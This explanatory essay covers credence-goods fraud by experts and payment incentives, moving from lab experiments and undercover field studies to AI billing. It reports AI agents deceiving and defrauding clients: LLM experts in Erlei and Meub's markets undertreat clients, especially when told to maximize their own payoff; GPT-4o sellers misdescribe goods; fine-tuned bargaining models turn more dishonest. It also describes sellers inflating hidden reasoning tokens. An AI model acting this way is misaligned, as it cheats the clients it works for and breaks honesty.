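With neither safeguard, making experts identifiable seems to have raised income by more than 5 per round when the experts had no stated objective, and to have lowered it by more than 5 when they were told to maximize their own payoff. Under verifiability, income rose by about 7 in the first case and just under 3 in the second. Erlei and Meub offer a partial explanation. Experts with no stated objective cheated somewhat less when clients could recognize them, with undertreatment falling from nearly 100% to 87%. Self-interested experts did not change, and clients kept going back to experts who had lost them money as long as the price was low.

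That doesn't account for swings of this size, and the published averages suggest that the cause was the mix of problems clients happened to have. When self-interested experts had neither safeguard and clients could not recognize them, 67% of potential clients traded, at an average price of 3.95, and every major problem went unsolved. If half of the trading clients had minor problems, as the design intends, clients would have averaged about 1.2 per round. The reported figure is 2.5, which requires about 69% of the trading clients to have had minor problems. The same calculation for identifiable experts gives 48%. Total earnings are higher in a market with more minor problems, whatever the experts do.

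The table below repeats this for the default and self-interested experts. It then recalculates total income as if exactly half the problems had been minor, keeping trade and treatment as reported.

| | Neither safeguard | Neither, experts identifiable | Verifiability | Verifiability, experts identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction: implied share of minor problems | 63% | 73% | 40% | 58% |
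| No instruction: recalculated income | 10.7 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| Own payoff: implied share of minor problems | 69% | 48% | 45% | 52% |
| Own payoff: recalculated income | 10.1 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 12.0 |

The recalculation is rough, because clients with different luck might have traded more or less often, but it removes most of the swings. All eight incomes end up near 12, which is what the market earns if everyone trades and gets the cheap treatment. On these figures, neither verifiability nor being identifiable helped or hurt much, and the harm that Erlei and Meub sometimes attribute to them is doubtful.

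Evidence from a different kind of market also suggests that putting sellers' money at stake works better than relying on reputation. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents traded ordinary goods that sellers could pass off as better than they were. Sellers misdescribed the goods in an average of 46 sales per run when only ratings restrained them. The average fell to 14 when they could also attach a deposit to a listing, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged it. The study had only five runs per condition, and buyers learned the true quality after each purchase. A client buying a credence good often doesn't learn it, so she wouldn't know when to challenge the seller.

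### Role-play and perfect diagnosis

The experts in both studies were playing a game, and their prompts made that clear. Where models played both sides, the prompt told them to pretend to be a participant and to find a strategy. Erlei's prompt for the markets with human clients called Claude a real participant but still told it to stay in character. In every version the expert dealt with a "Player B", and the instructions never mentioned a patient or a driver. The default expert was given no objective, but its prompt also told it to pretend, so its cheating is weak evidence of how an AI agent treats someone who has hired it to repair software. Claude's undertreatment at equal markups is stronger evidence, because its prompt mentioned real people's money and its instructions gave it no reason to prefer the cheap treatment.

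Changing one sentence could turn a market of near-universal fraud into a nearly honest one. That is encouraging when the client writes the sentence, but less so when the seller controls it. Training can also change behaviour. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studied models that bargain with private information and found that fine-tuning them to make money led to better deals and more dishonesty.

The results differ between models too. When Claude played both clients and experts, no client bought from any expert without liability, whatever the instruction, whereas GPT-5.1's total-payoff expert attracted nearly every client. Erlei also tried several other models, but they could not follow the rules of the game consistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old and newer models have also replaced GPT-5.1, so the exact rates of fraud may not apply to the agents people use today.

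The other limitation is in the design, so newer models would not remove it. Every expert received a free diagnosis that was always correct, and the costly treatment never failed. The studies therefore measure only how willing a model is to cheat when it knows the answer. Liability looks especially good under these conditions, because an expert who must solve the problem always can. An agent that mistakes a major problem for a minor one would supply the wrong treatment under any of the four instructions.

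## What undercover customers find in real expert markets

Outside the laboratory, mechanics and dentists have to find the problem themselves and sometimes get it wrong. Researchers study them by sending in an undercover customer whose problem the researchers already understand, then recording what the expert recommends or charges. *Automobile Protection Association Auto Repair Investigation* (Greco and Iny, 2001) describes the "Mousetrap", a Canadian consumer group's test car with one fault that was easy to find and fix. The group had replaced or checked every related part, so a garage had no good reason to replace any of those parts.

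The Mousetrap tested honesty and competence together. To separate them, economists usually give every expert the same problem and change one detail, such as how much the customer seems to know or who will pay. Medical researchers use trained actors, called standardized patients, in much the same way.

### Mechanics who missed a loose cable

The economist Henry Schneider took a used Subaru with a missing tail-light to garages after loosening the battery cable and draining some of the coolant. He told each mechanic that the car had failed to start a few times and asked for a thorough inspection. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that in 91 visits, mechanics missed at least one defect about 80% of the time and recommended unnecessary repairs about 30% of the time.

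A newspaper article by David Leonhardt, reposted in Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), gives more detail for 40 garages. Only 27 found the loose cable, although Schneider had described its main symptom to them. Eleven mentioned the coolant, and ten recommended expensive and plainly unnecessary work, such as a new battery or starter motor. According to a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Problem LXVII in the Marketization of Health Care*, only about 20% of the garages deserved a passing grade, even though Schneider did not count a missed tail-light against them.

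Fraud is a poor explanation for most of the missed defects, because a garage that overlooks a tail-light loses a sale. The recommendations to replace the starter motor are harder to interpret. A mechanic earns money from the replacement, but one who missed the cable may sincerely believe that the starter is to blame. If most of the ten garages that gave bad recommendations were among the thirteen that missed the cable, incompetence could explain much of the bad advice.

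Schneider also varied whether the garage could expect repeat business. On some visits he had moving boxes in the car and said he was leaving the area, while on others he gave a nearby address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic. A garage that cheated strategically would recommend more unnecessary repairs to the customer who was leaving. Garages did charge that customer more for the diagnosis, an average of $59.75 against $37.70, so they had evidently paid attention to his story. But their diagnoses were no worse, and they recommended similar repairs at similar prices. This fits incompetence better than calculated fraud, though 91 visits may be too few to detect a modest difference.

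### Passengers who don't know the way or the tariff

Taxi drivers usually know the way, so a detour is less likely to be a mistake than a bad diagnosis is. In 2013, Balafoutas and others published a study of 348 undercover rides in Athens, which Kerschbamer and Sutter, two of its authors, describe in their survey. Three testers took separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination, one right after another. The first only named the destination, in Greek. The second also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the place and said he didn't know the city well. The third said the same as the second, but in English.

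Taxi tariffs are the same throughout Greece. A driver could therefore assume that the second passenger knew the tariff but not the route, and that the third probably knew neither. Each tester carried a GPS logger, so the researchers could compare the routes and calculate the correct fare for the route driven.

Drivers took both strangers on longer detours than the local passenger, and the detours for the two strangers did not differ significantly. These detours made up about 5% of an average trip of 13 km. Drivers overcharged 23% of the English speakers but only 6% of the Greek speakers. The theory predicts that experts will substitute unnecessary work for false bills when a client can check the bill but not the need for the work, and drivers mostly did this with the Greek-speaking stranger. However, drivers may have been readier to cheat foreigners, and this design can't distinguish that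 from exploiting their ignorance of the tariff.

Overcharged passengers lost about €3 each, while detours cost less than €1 on average. Averaged over all the English-speaking passengers, overcharging came to only about €0.70 a ride. Drivers charged 77% of these passengers the correct fare for their route, even though they would have kept any extra money and were unlikely to see the passengers again.

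### When someone else pays

Insured patients tend to cost more to treat than uninsured ones. People who expect to need care may be more likely to buy insurance, and once insured they may ask for more care. Doctors may also prescribe more for the patient's benefit, knowing that the insurer will pay. Kerschbamer and Sutter discuss a further explanation, which they and their co-authors call second-degree moral hazard. In this case, the expert profits from extra work and expects less resistance from a client who isn't paying for it.

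Balafoutas and others tested this in a second Athens study, with 400 rides. All passengers told the driver they didn't know the city and would need a receipt. Some added that their employer would reimburse them, and these passengers were about 17% more likely to pay too much. Drivers did not take them on more detours, perhaps because passengers still lose time on a long route even if their employer refunds the fare, and so still have a reason to object.

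Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) found a much larger effect in Austrian computer repair shops. They bought identical refurbished computers and tampered with one memory module in each, so that the computer would not start and displayed a specific error message. Testers took the computers to 61 shops, about a quarter of those in the country. Every tester asked for a bill, and some said they needed it for an insurance company. The average price was €70 for testers who didn't mention insurance and €129 for those who did.

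University technicians then examined the computers to see what the shops had done. About two-thirds of the increase, or €40, came from overcharging for working time. Shops billed insured customers for roughly 30 extra minutes, although replacing the module takes only 10 to 15. The rest came from unnecessary repairs, which the researchers found only among insured customers. These repairs could push a bill above €200.

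In both studies the researchers wrote the script and chose the problem, so the results can't be explained by customers being sicker or more demanding. Billing a customer for hours nobody worked can't be a kindness either. Kindness is harder to rule out in medicine, because a doctor may think the expensive drug is better. An experiment by Lu (2014) in Chinese hospitals, which the survey also covers, separated kindness from profit by varying whether the doctor believed the patient had insurance and whether the doctor expected a share of what the patient spent on drugs. Doctors who expected a share wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. When doctors expected no share, insurance made no difference to what they prescribed. If doctors were merely being generous with the insurer's money, they would have prescribed more expensive drugs to insured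 patients in both cases.

Financial advisers have a similar stake in their advice because they have to win customers as well as judge which products suit them. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, one likely result is that customers get unsuitable products.

Insurance can also change the client's behaviour. In a laboratory experiment by Huck and others with 224 participants, all the patients in a session shared the cost of unnecessary treatment. With this insurance, patients went to the doctor more often, and doctors overtreated them more often. Competition between doctors reduced the overtreatment but didn't fully remove the effect of insurance.

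### Dentists with free appointments

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one man in his twenties to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had a small patch of decay confined to the enamel. Four reference dentists had examined him beforehand and agreed that he needed no filling under the Swiss guidelines. He brought the same x-ray to every visit and asked for a cost estimate if the dentist proposed treatment. Swiss adults pay for most dental care themselves, so insurance can't explain much of what the study found.

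Fifty dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, then about $550. One dentist recommended six fillings, and between them the dentists proposed filling at least 13 different teeth.

The dentists who recommended fillings had more free time. Their next available appointment was 6.2 working days away on average, compared with 9.8 days for the others, and each additional day of waiting was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the chance of an unnecessary filling. This is consistent with dentists using fillings to occupy empty hours. Neither a dentist's price level nor the number of dentists nearby made a significant difference. Waiting times varied widely both in areas with many dentists and in areas with few, so a dentist with many competitors nearby isn't necessarily short of patients.

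The researchers controlled two features of the patient, though not the waiting times. On half of the visits he wore cheap clothes and said he was a student, and on the other half he wore a good suit and an expensive watch and said he worked as a translator at a bank. He also told half of the dentists that he had sent his x-ray to an online advice service and was waiting for its opinion. The table shows how many dentists recommended a filling.

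| How the patient appeared | No mention of online advice | Waiting for online advice |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 17 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Well-paid translator | 9 of 45 | 12 of 45 |

The prospect of a second diagnosis had no significant effect on the recommendations. Dentists billed slightly more for examining the patient who mentioned it, partly for items that the reference dentists considered unnecessary, but this difference was only weakly significant.

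Gottschalk and colleagues contrast this with experiments in Chinese hospitals, where test patients complained of flu-like symptoms. When patients signalled that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics, the share who received a prescription fell from 64% to 39%. A patient can learn a general rule about flu and antibiotics from a leaflet, but the need for a filling depends on the particular tooth, and a dentist can defend his own reading of an x-ray. Showing some knowledge can also fail to help in computer repair. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023) finds that customers who gave the shop their own correct diagnosis paid no less for the repair, while those who gave an incorrect one paid more than twice as much.

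### Which harm shows up in which trade

Trades differ partly because of what the customer can see. A computer owner doesn't watch the repair, so a shop can bill for an extra half hour it never worked. A patient would notice a charge for a filling that was never placed, so a dentist who wants more income has to recommend treatment and carry it out. In taxis, the harm depends on whether the passenger knows the tariff.

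The rest of the difference comes from the design of the studies. Schneider asked garages for a diagnosis and an estimate, so his main results concern the advice and can't show how often garages bill for work they haven't done. Rasch and Waibel studied this using data from the German Automobile Association's undercover tests of 134 garages. Garages billed for a repair they had not performed in 4.5% of cases. Overcharging was more common at garages in financial difficulty and at those close to a motorway exit, where more of the customers are passing through. It was less common at more competent garages and at those with many competitors within 10 km. These are correlations, since the garages' locations and finances were not assigned at random.

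The dental study couldn't detect undertreatment because its patient needed no treatment. Gottschalk and colleagues chose such a patient deliberately, since it would have been unethical to leave serious decay untreated while the patient visited 180 dentists. The absence of undertreatment from their results is therefore not evidence that it is rare in dentistry.

### When a wrong recommendation is evidence of fraud

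The number of wrong recommendations is an upper limit on the number of fraudulent ones, because it includes honest mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues tried to make mistakes unlikely by choosing an easy case, and their reference dentists thought it left hardly any room for diagnostic error. Gottschalk and colleagues still concede that errors may explain part of their results. The 13 different teeth that dentists recommended treating go well beyond the few blemishes on the x-ray, but some dentists may have misread the x-ray rather than invented work.

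Gottschalk and colleagues' best argument against a pure-error explanation is that a patient's clothes should not affect an honest reading of an x-ray. But that comparison rests on 17 dentists against 9, and the gap disappears among patients who mentioned online advice. One of the reference dentists also suggested that a dentist might have an innocent reason to fill a poorer patient's tooth early, if he doubted the patient would come back for check-ups. The link with waiting times could also have another explanation, since poor diagnosticians may lose patients and so have more free appointments. Gottschalk and colleagues doubt this effect is strong, because patients can't observe the quality of a diagnosis and may judge a dentist by his friendliness.

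Changing only who pays gives much better evidence of intent. A technician should misunderstand an error message equally often whether or not the customer has insurance, so honest error can't easily explain the extra €59. Kerschbamer and Sutter argue that more thorough testing of insured computers is also an unlikely explanation, because most shops bill by the half hour, which already leaves time for other tests after a 10-minute repair. The €59 is closer to a lower limit on fraud than to a full measure of it, because some shops may have cheated the uninsured customers too. Some shops may also have been incompetent, since three of the 61 said that the computer could not be repaired.

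Experiments that vary only what the customer seems to know are less conclusive than Lu's. A driver may pay more attention to the route when his passenger would notice a wrong turn, so some of the detours for passengers who seem new to the city could be carelessness. Lu varies the doctor's own gain as well as the patient's insurance, and the difference in prescriptions between insured and uninsured patients appears only when the doctor stands to earn from prescribing.

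Habit is another possible cause of unnecessary work. Beck and others had 96 professional car mechanics play the expert in the 2011 laboratory market, where the diagnosis is always correct. The mechanics responded to liability and verifiability much as students did, but they overtreated more. Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that the mechanics had brought a rule of thumb from work, where diagnoses are uncertain and customers complain about failed repairs but rarely discover unnecessary ones. The difference in overtreatment between mechanics and students shrank over repeated rounds until it was no longer significant. A mechanic who follows such a rule at work may replace a working starter motor without having misdiagnosed the car or decided to cheat its owner.

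## How payment by volume or by head changes the amount of work

In Zurich, dentists with unfilled appointments recommended more unnecessary fillings than busy ones. This suggests that how much work an expert recommends depends partly on what he could earn from it. Health economists have tried to measure this effect since the 1970s, mostly by comparing two ways of paying doctors. Fee-for-service pays for each item of work, so a doctor usually earns more by doing more. Capitation pays a fixed amount for each patient, so the cost of any extra work comes out of the doctor's own income.

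### Supplier-induced demand and how to test for it

Supplier-induced demand is work that a client accepts only because the expert who profits from it recommends it. The economists Robert Evans (1974) and Victor Fuchs (1978) were early contributors to the idea. In an ordinary market, new sellers have to cut prices to win customers. But if more surgeons move to an area and each has fewer patients, they may be able to keep up their incomes by recommending more operations to the patients they still have.

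The simplest test is whether areas with more doctors also have more treatment per person. But more illness may cause both, since doctors tend to open practices where there are patients to treat. More doctors also mean shorter journeys and waits, so some people with real problems come in who would otherwise have stayed at home.

Economists tried to solve this with two-stage least squares. They first predicted the number of doctors in each area from something that attracts doctors but doesn't affect patients' need for care, such as how pleasant the area is to live in. They then checked whether the predicted number explained the amount of treatment.

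In *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, Dranove and Wehner (1994) applied this method of testing for induced demand to childbirth, a service that obstetricians can hardly talk anyone into. The results appeared to show that obstetricians were causing births. Dranove and Wehner traced this absurd result to at least two faults. The first stage was not identified, because nothing in it moved the supply of obstetricians independently of the demand for them. The method also failed to account properly for women who cross a border to give birth, which makes it look as if places with many obstetricians produce more babies.

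Better tests use a change in doctors' pay that is unrelated to their patients' health. The expected effect of such a change depends on how much doctors care about their patients.

### A doctor who weighs profit against benefit

Ellis and McGuire wrote *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (1986) after Medicare, the American public insurance programme for the elderly, began in 1983 to pay hospitals a fixed amount per admission based on the diagnosis. In Ellis and McGuire's model, the hospital keeps the profit, and the doctor weighs that profit against the patient's benefit. The version here gives the profit to the doctor, which doesn't change the arithmetic. The patient is fully insured and accepts whatever the doctor recommends.

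The doctor chooses the quantity of treatment *q* that maximizes

(*p* − *c*)*q* + *aB*(*q*)

where *p* is his fee per unit, *c* is his cost per unit and *B*(*q*) is the patient's benefit, measured in money. The number *a* is the weight he gives to her benefit relative to his own profit. At *a* = 1 he values the two equally, and Ellis and McGuire call him a perfect agent. They think that *a* usually lies between 0 and 1.

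Suppose that *B*(*q*) = 20*q* − *q*² and *c* = 4. At quantity *q*, a little more treatment is worth 20 − 2*q* per unit to the patient. This value falls as *q* rises, and beyond 10 units more treatment harms her, for example by exposing her to infection during a longer hospital stay. The efficient quantity is 8, where the value of more treatment equals its cost (20 − 2*q* = 4).

The doctor stops at a different point, where his profit on more treatment and the weight he gives to her benefit add up to zero:

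(*p* − 4) + *a*(20 − 2*q*) = 0, so *q* = 10 + (*p* − 4)/2*a*

A doctor with *a* = 0.5 supplies 12 units at a fee of 6 per unit. The last four units cost 16 but leave the patient no better off, because her total benefit is 96 at either 8 or 12 units. Under capitation the fee per unit is zero, and he supplies only 6 units.

A fee equal to the doctor's cost doesn't solve the problem either. He then has no financial stake in the quantity, so he gives the patient everything that helps, which is 10 units. In the market that Dulleck and Kerschbamer studied, it was enough that the expert had nothing to gain from the wrong treatment, because the client paid the bill and wanted to avoid unnecessary costs. Here the insurer pays, and neither doctor nor patient has a reason to stop at 8.

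A partial fee of 2 brings the quantity back to 8. The doctor loses 2 on each unit. At 8 units, further treatment is worth 4 per unit to the patient and therefore 2 to the doctor, which equals his loss on it. To keep him in business, the payer adds a fixed sum of at least 16 per patient. Ellis and McGuire call this a mixed system.

### Why the right mix depends on the doctor

The same calculation for doctors who care less or more gives these quantities:

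| Weight on patient's benefit (*a*) | Fee of 6 | Fee of 4 | Fee of 2 | Capitation | Fee that gives 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The right fee is *c*(1 − *a*). A perfect agent needs no fee because he takes full account of the patient's benefit and the cost. A doctor who cares less would skimp under capitation, so the payer has to cover part of his cost. The less a doctor cares, the more he reacts to the fee. Switching from a fee of 6 to capitation makes the least caring doctor's patient lose 12 units, compared with 3 for the perfect agent's patient.

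A payer who offers every doctor a fee of 2 therefore gets too much treatment from some and too little from others. To set even an average fee well, the payer needs to know *a*. Ellis and McGuire suggest estimating it by comparing how doctors respond to fees with how fully informed patients respond to prices. In the example, an informed patient paying for herself would buy half a unit less each time the price rose by 1. A doctor with *a* = 0.5 supplies one unit less each time the fee falls by 1. Dividing the patient's response by the doctor's gives *a*. But fully informed patients are rare when the service is a credence good.

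If *a* = 0, the doctor considers only his own profit. He supplies as much as the patient will accept if the fee exceeds his cost, and as little as he can get away with if it doesn't. Erlei and Meub's language models had roughly this objective when told to maximize their own payoff, while the instruction to maximize total payoff described a perfect agent. Whoever writes an AI agent's instructions can therefore influence *a* as well as the payment, although the client may see neither.

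### The laboratory test

For *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* (2011), Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen recruited 42 medical students in Bonn to act as doctors. Each student chose between 0 and 10 services for each of 15 imaginary patients. The screen listed the student's profit and the patient's benefit for every possible choice, so no student had to make a diagnosis. The patients' total benefit determined a real donation to a charity that treats eye disease, enough for about nine cataract operations.

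Twenty students earned a fee for each service and 22 earned a fixed sum per patient. The patients needed 3, 5 or 7 services, depending on how ill they were.

| Services the patient needed | Average supplied: fee-for-service | Average supplied: capitation | Benefit lost: fee-for-service | Benefit lost: capitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
| 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
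| 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |
| All patients | 6.60 | 4.40 | 10% | 13% |

Students supplied a third less under capitation than under fee-for-service. The healthiest patients did better under capitation and the sicker ones seemed to do better under fee-for-service, though only the difference for the healthiest was statistically significant. The pattern may partly reflect the rising cost of each additional service. Going from 2 to 3 services cost the student 0.5 in the experiment's currency, while going from 6 to 7 cost 1.3, so treating a sick patient properly under capitation meant giving up more money.

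Most students compromised between profit and patient benefit, as the model assumes for doctors with *a* above zero. Only six of the 42 gave every patient the best treatment, and none chose the most profitable quantity every time. About 8% of choices maximized profit.

The experiment covers only part of medical practice, and the students earned only about €7 each. *Monitoring institutions in health care markets* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and Waibel, 2020) reports that later experiments by Brosig-Koch and others found qualitatively similar results with practising doctors. It also cites evidence that professional norms make people in the doctor's role put more weight on patients' benefits. The value of *a* may therefore depend on training and on how a task is presented, which makes it harder to apply a laboratory estimate to a hospital.

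### When the fee changes

In 1997 Medicare merged the 210 regions it used to adjust doctors' fees for local costs into 89. Each new region got a single adjustment based on average costs, so fees rose in some counties and fell in others for reasons unrelated to residents' health. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, used these changes to estimate how doctors respond to fees. A 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care.

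Doctors responded to higher fees mostly by supplying more intensive services, and hardly changed the number of services. The increase was concentrated in elective procedures such as cataract surgery, while dialysis and cancer treatment barely changed. This pattern is consistent with doctors caring about their patients. Once a surgeon has repaired every broken hip, another hip operation would only do harm, so a higher fee can't persuade him to do many more. Many more people would benefit a little from cataract surgery, so a higher fee can affect whether surgeons operate on them.

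Clemens and Gottlieb estimate that a 1% rise in fees produces 1.5% more care in the long run, but the size of the response is uncertain because the standard error is 0.9. They also found no significant effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks among patients with cardiovascular disease, though these estimates are imprecise too. This is weak evidence that the additional care was useless, because these outcomes wouldn't reflect benefits such as better eyesight after a cataract operation.

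*Healing the Poor* (Chen and Lakdawalla, 2016) found that when fees rose, doctors expanded treatment more for richer Medicare patients than for poorer ones. A likely reason is that Medicare patients paid part of the bill themselves, and poorer patients resisted the extra payments. If so, the client's budget partly limits the volume of work, but it does little to help her tell necessary work from unnecessary work.

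### When doctors lose income

A fee cut gives a doctor less reason to provide each service, but it also lowers his income, and he may respond by doing more. American budget officials assumed that this second effect was strong enough for doctors to make up 30% to 50% of a fee cut with additional work. Clemens and Gottlieb found instead that care fell where fees fell.

In Ellis and McGuire's formula, a doctor who loses patients treats each remaining one exactly as before, as long as *a*, the weight he puts on patients' benefit, stays constant. Supplier-induced demand requires a further assumption, such as that *a* falls when he is short of money. Ma, Norton and Lee explain in *Mind the information gap* that a good test of induced demand needs an outside shock to doctors' income and two treatments that can replace each other but pay the doctor different amounts.

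Fertility in the United States fell by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982, leaving obstetricians with fewer deliveries. Gruber and Owings (1996), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, argue that obstetricians responded by performing more caesareans, which paid them more than normal births. As evidence, they report a strong correlation within states between falling fertility and caesarean use. Comparing each state with itself removes lasting differences between states, but not every change in who was giving birth. If smaller families meant a larger share of first births, for example, some of the increase could have had a medical reason.

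Two later reforms also suggest that doctors do more work when they lose income. *Physician Induced Demand and Financial Incentives*, a study of large-scale fee changes, reports that doctors provided more of the services that had become more profitable, but also added consultations after losing a lot of revenue. The added consultations affected total costs more than switching between services did. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2024) reviews work by Coudin and others, which found that price controls in France raised the number of procedures by more than 80%. Whether a fee cut reduces the amount of work therefore seems to depend on how much income the doctor loses and what else he can sell.

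### When the payment is fixed

In a review revised in July 2025, Currie and colleagues conclude that paying by head (capitation) lowers the intensity of care, as most economists would expect. In a study by Ding and Liu, doctors paid this way used 12.2% fewer resources, mostly by cutting physical therapy and diagnostic tests, and outcomes didn't change. Currie and colleagues caution that some of the reduction in such studies may reflect unrecorded services, because a doctor who earns nothing for a service has little reason to record it.

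Fixed payments also give doctors new ways to raise their income. A hospital with a fixed payment per admission profits from admitting people who need little care and loses money on those who need a lot. If the payment depends on the diagnosis, the hospital also profits from a more serious diagnosis. Ellis and McGuire expected these responses, and they cite an estimate that reclassifying patients explained three-quarters of the apparent rise in the severity of hospital cases between 1981 and 1984.

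More recent schemes have had similar problems. In South Carolina, a public insurance programme for people on low incomes moved doctors to capitated contracts that paid more for patients with certain chronic conditions and penalized doctors who screened few children for them. Chorniy and others followed the same children through the change and found that diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder rose by 11.6% and asthma diagnoses by 8.2%, while hospital stays and emergency visits didn't change. Some of the new diagnoses may have been correct, since the contracts also encouraged screening. In New Jersey, doctors could earn bonuses for reducing costs at participating hospitals. They sent the patients who were cheapest to treat to those hospitals, and overall costs stayed the same.

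A mixed system weakens these incentives because the fixed sum can be smaller. In the example with *a* = 0.5, the payment under pure capitation must be at least 24 per patient to cover the cost of 6 units, while a fixed sum of 16 is enough to support 8 units under the mixed system. The provider therefore gains less from a patient who needs almost nothing and loses less on one who needs a lot.

### Doctors as patients

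If doctors recommend unnecessary caesareans to patients who can't judge the need, they should do so less often when the patient is a doctor. Johnson and Rehavi (2015), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, found that doctors giving birth were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable women. Only about a quarter of this gap came from differences in where and from whom the two groups got their care. Currie and colleagues, citing the 2016 version of the study, put the gap at about 6% for unscheduled caesareans.

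Johnson and Rehavi also compared ordinary hospitals with hospitals owned by health maintenance organizations, insurers that provide care themselves and give doctors different financial incentives. These incentives did not affect caesarean rates for mothers who were doctors, but they did for other mothers. *Physician-mothers have lower C-section rates*, a post on the blog The Incidental Economist, reports that the doctors and their babies also had fewer health problems than other patients, and that hospitals charged both groups about the same for a given type of delivery. It therefore seems unlikely that the doctors went without caesareans they needed.

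This is some of the best evidence for induced demand because it connects the effect of money to what the patient knows, but it doesn't show how knowledge protects her. Currie and colleagues point out that doctors who are patients may push back against a bad recommendation, or that their colleagues may never make one to a fellow doctor. An ordinary patient could learn more about childbirth so that she can push back too, but she could do little to make her doctor treat her like a colleague.

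### The case that induced demand is small

Several studies have found that how doctors are paid has little or no effect on the amount of care. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues cite research from Ontario that found the same hospital use under fee-for-service and capitation, and a Norwegian study that found little effect of payment after controlling for differences between patients and between doctors. Field studies often compare doctors who chose how to be paid, so differences between those doctors can hide a real effect of payment or create a false one.

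Sceptics can also point to Lefevre's *Physician induced demand for cesarean sections* (2014), which used more than 1.3 million American deliveries to test whether doctors perform more caesareans just before leisure periods to protect their time off. She estimated an effect close to zero. However, Currie and colleagues describe a Spanish hospital where unscheduled caesareans were more common between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m., although the mothers were medically similar to those who gave birth at other hours. Both studies concern doctors' convenience, so they provide little evidence about the effect of fees.

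A different objection is that doctors treat similar patients differently because they hold different beliefs about what works. Cutler and others classified some doctors as "cowboys", who recommend aggressive treatment beyond clinical guidelines, and some as "comforters", who favour palliative care for the severely ill. Among elderly heart attack patients, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's share of cowboys was associated with 13% higher annual spending and no difference in survival.

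In Currie and colleagues' model, beliefs can produce such differences without any profit motive. Each patient either needs intensive treatment or doesn't, and the doctor sees only a noisy signal of which. Suppose the signal averages 1 for patients who need the treatment and −1 for those who don't, with a standard deviation of 1, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A doctor who believes that 30% of his patients need the treatment should give it when the signal exceeds 0.42. One who believes that 70% need it should give it when the signal exceeds −0.42. A patient who doesn't need the treatment has an 8% chance of getting it from the first doctor and a 28% chance from the second. If better diagnosis halves the standard deviation, these chances fall to 1% and 4%, because the doctors rely less on their prior beliefs.

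Doctors' beliefs about treatment can also change. David Molitor found that when cardiologists move to a region where an invasive heart test is one percentage point more common, their own use of it rises by about 0.6 percentage points within a year. They may be learning from new colleagues, or may have chosen a region that suited them.

These findings are compatible with payment having a strong effect. In Ellis and McGuire's formula, a doctor who overestimates the benefit of treatment supplies more at every fee, but he responds to a change in the fee just as he would if he judged the benefit correctly. A study of the same doctors before and after a fee change can isolate the effect of the incentive, whereas a comparison of regions mixes it with the effect of doctors' beliefs.

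However, payment reform is a poor remedy for a mistaken belief. Suppose a perfect agent thinks each unit of treatment is worth 4 more than it is. Under capitation he supplies 10 units instead of 8, even though he pays for them all himself. To bring him back to 8, the payer would have to charge him an extra 4 per unit, and would first have to know that he was wrong. An AI agent that overestimates how much research a question needs poses the same problem, whether its seller bills by the token (a word or part of a word) or charges a fixed price.

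## Billing for AI work the client cannot see

A doctor who recommends an extra test usually earns the fee for it. An AI agent decides how to do the work, but the firm that sells the agent sets the prices, keeps the usage records and collects the money. The firm can therefore cheat the client even if the agent does the work honestly.

Such a seller could overtreat by setting the agent to reason longer or take more steps than the task needs, undertreat by running a cheaper model than the one the client chose, and overcharge by billing for tokens that no model produced. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes all three harms and attributes them to the profit motive rather than malice. These possibilities are not evidence that any particular firm does this, and most research on false bills uses simulated sellers.

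Clients have little to check a bill against. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and most large sellers hide it, partly so that rivals can't copy it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes documentation from OpenAI and Google confirming that they charge for this reasoning as output. On four OpenAI models in use in 2025, Sun and colleagues counted between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for each token of the answer. At the lower ratio, about 96% of the output tokens a client pays for are hidden.

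### More reasoning than the task needs

Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, give an example of how token billing rewards sellers for using too many tokens. A seller's model diagnoses 70% of cases correctly with brief reasoning and 90% with long reasoning. The seller charges its costs plus 25%, and the client values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

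| Per diagnosis | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the client | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Seller's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Client's gain | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Seller's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |

With long reasoning, the client pays 94 cents more for an improvement worth 40 cents, and the seller's profit quadruples. The only competitor in the example can't prevent this because its best offer leaves the client with 38 cents. In experiments with open models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that such markets could be up to 19% inefficient.

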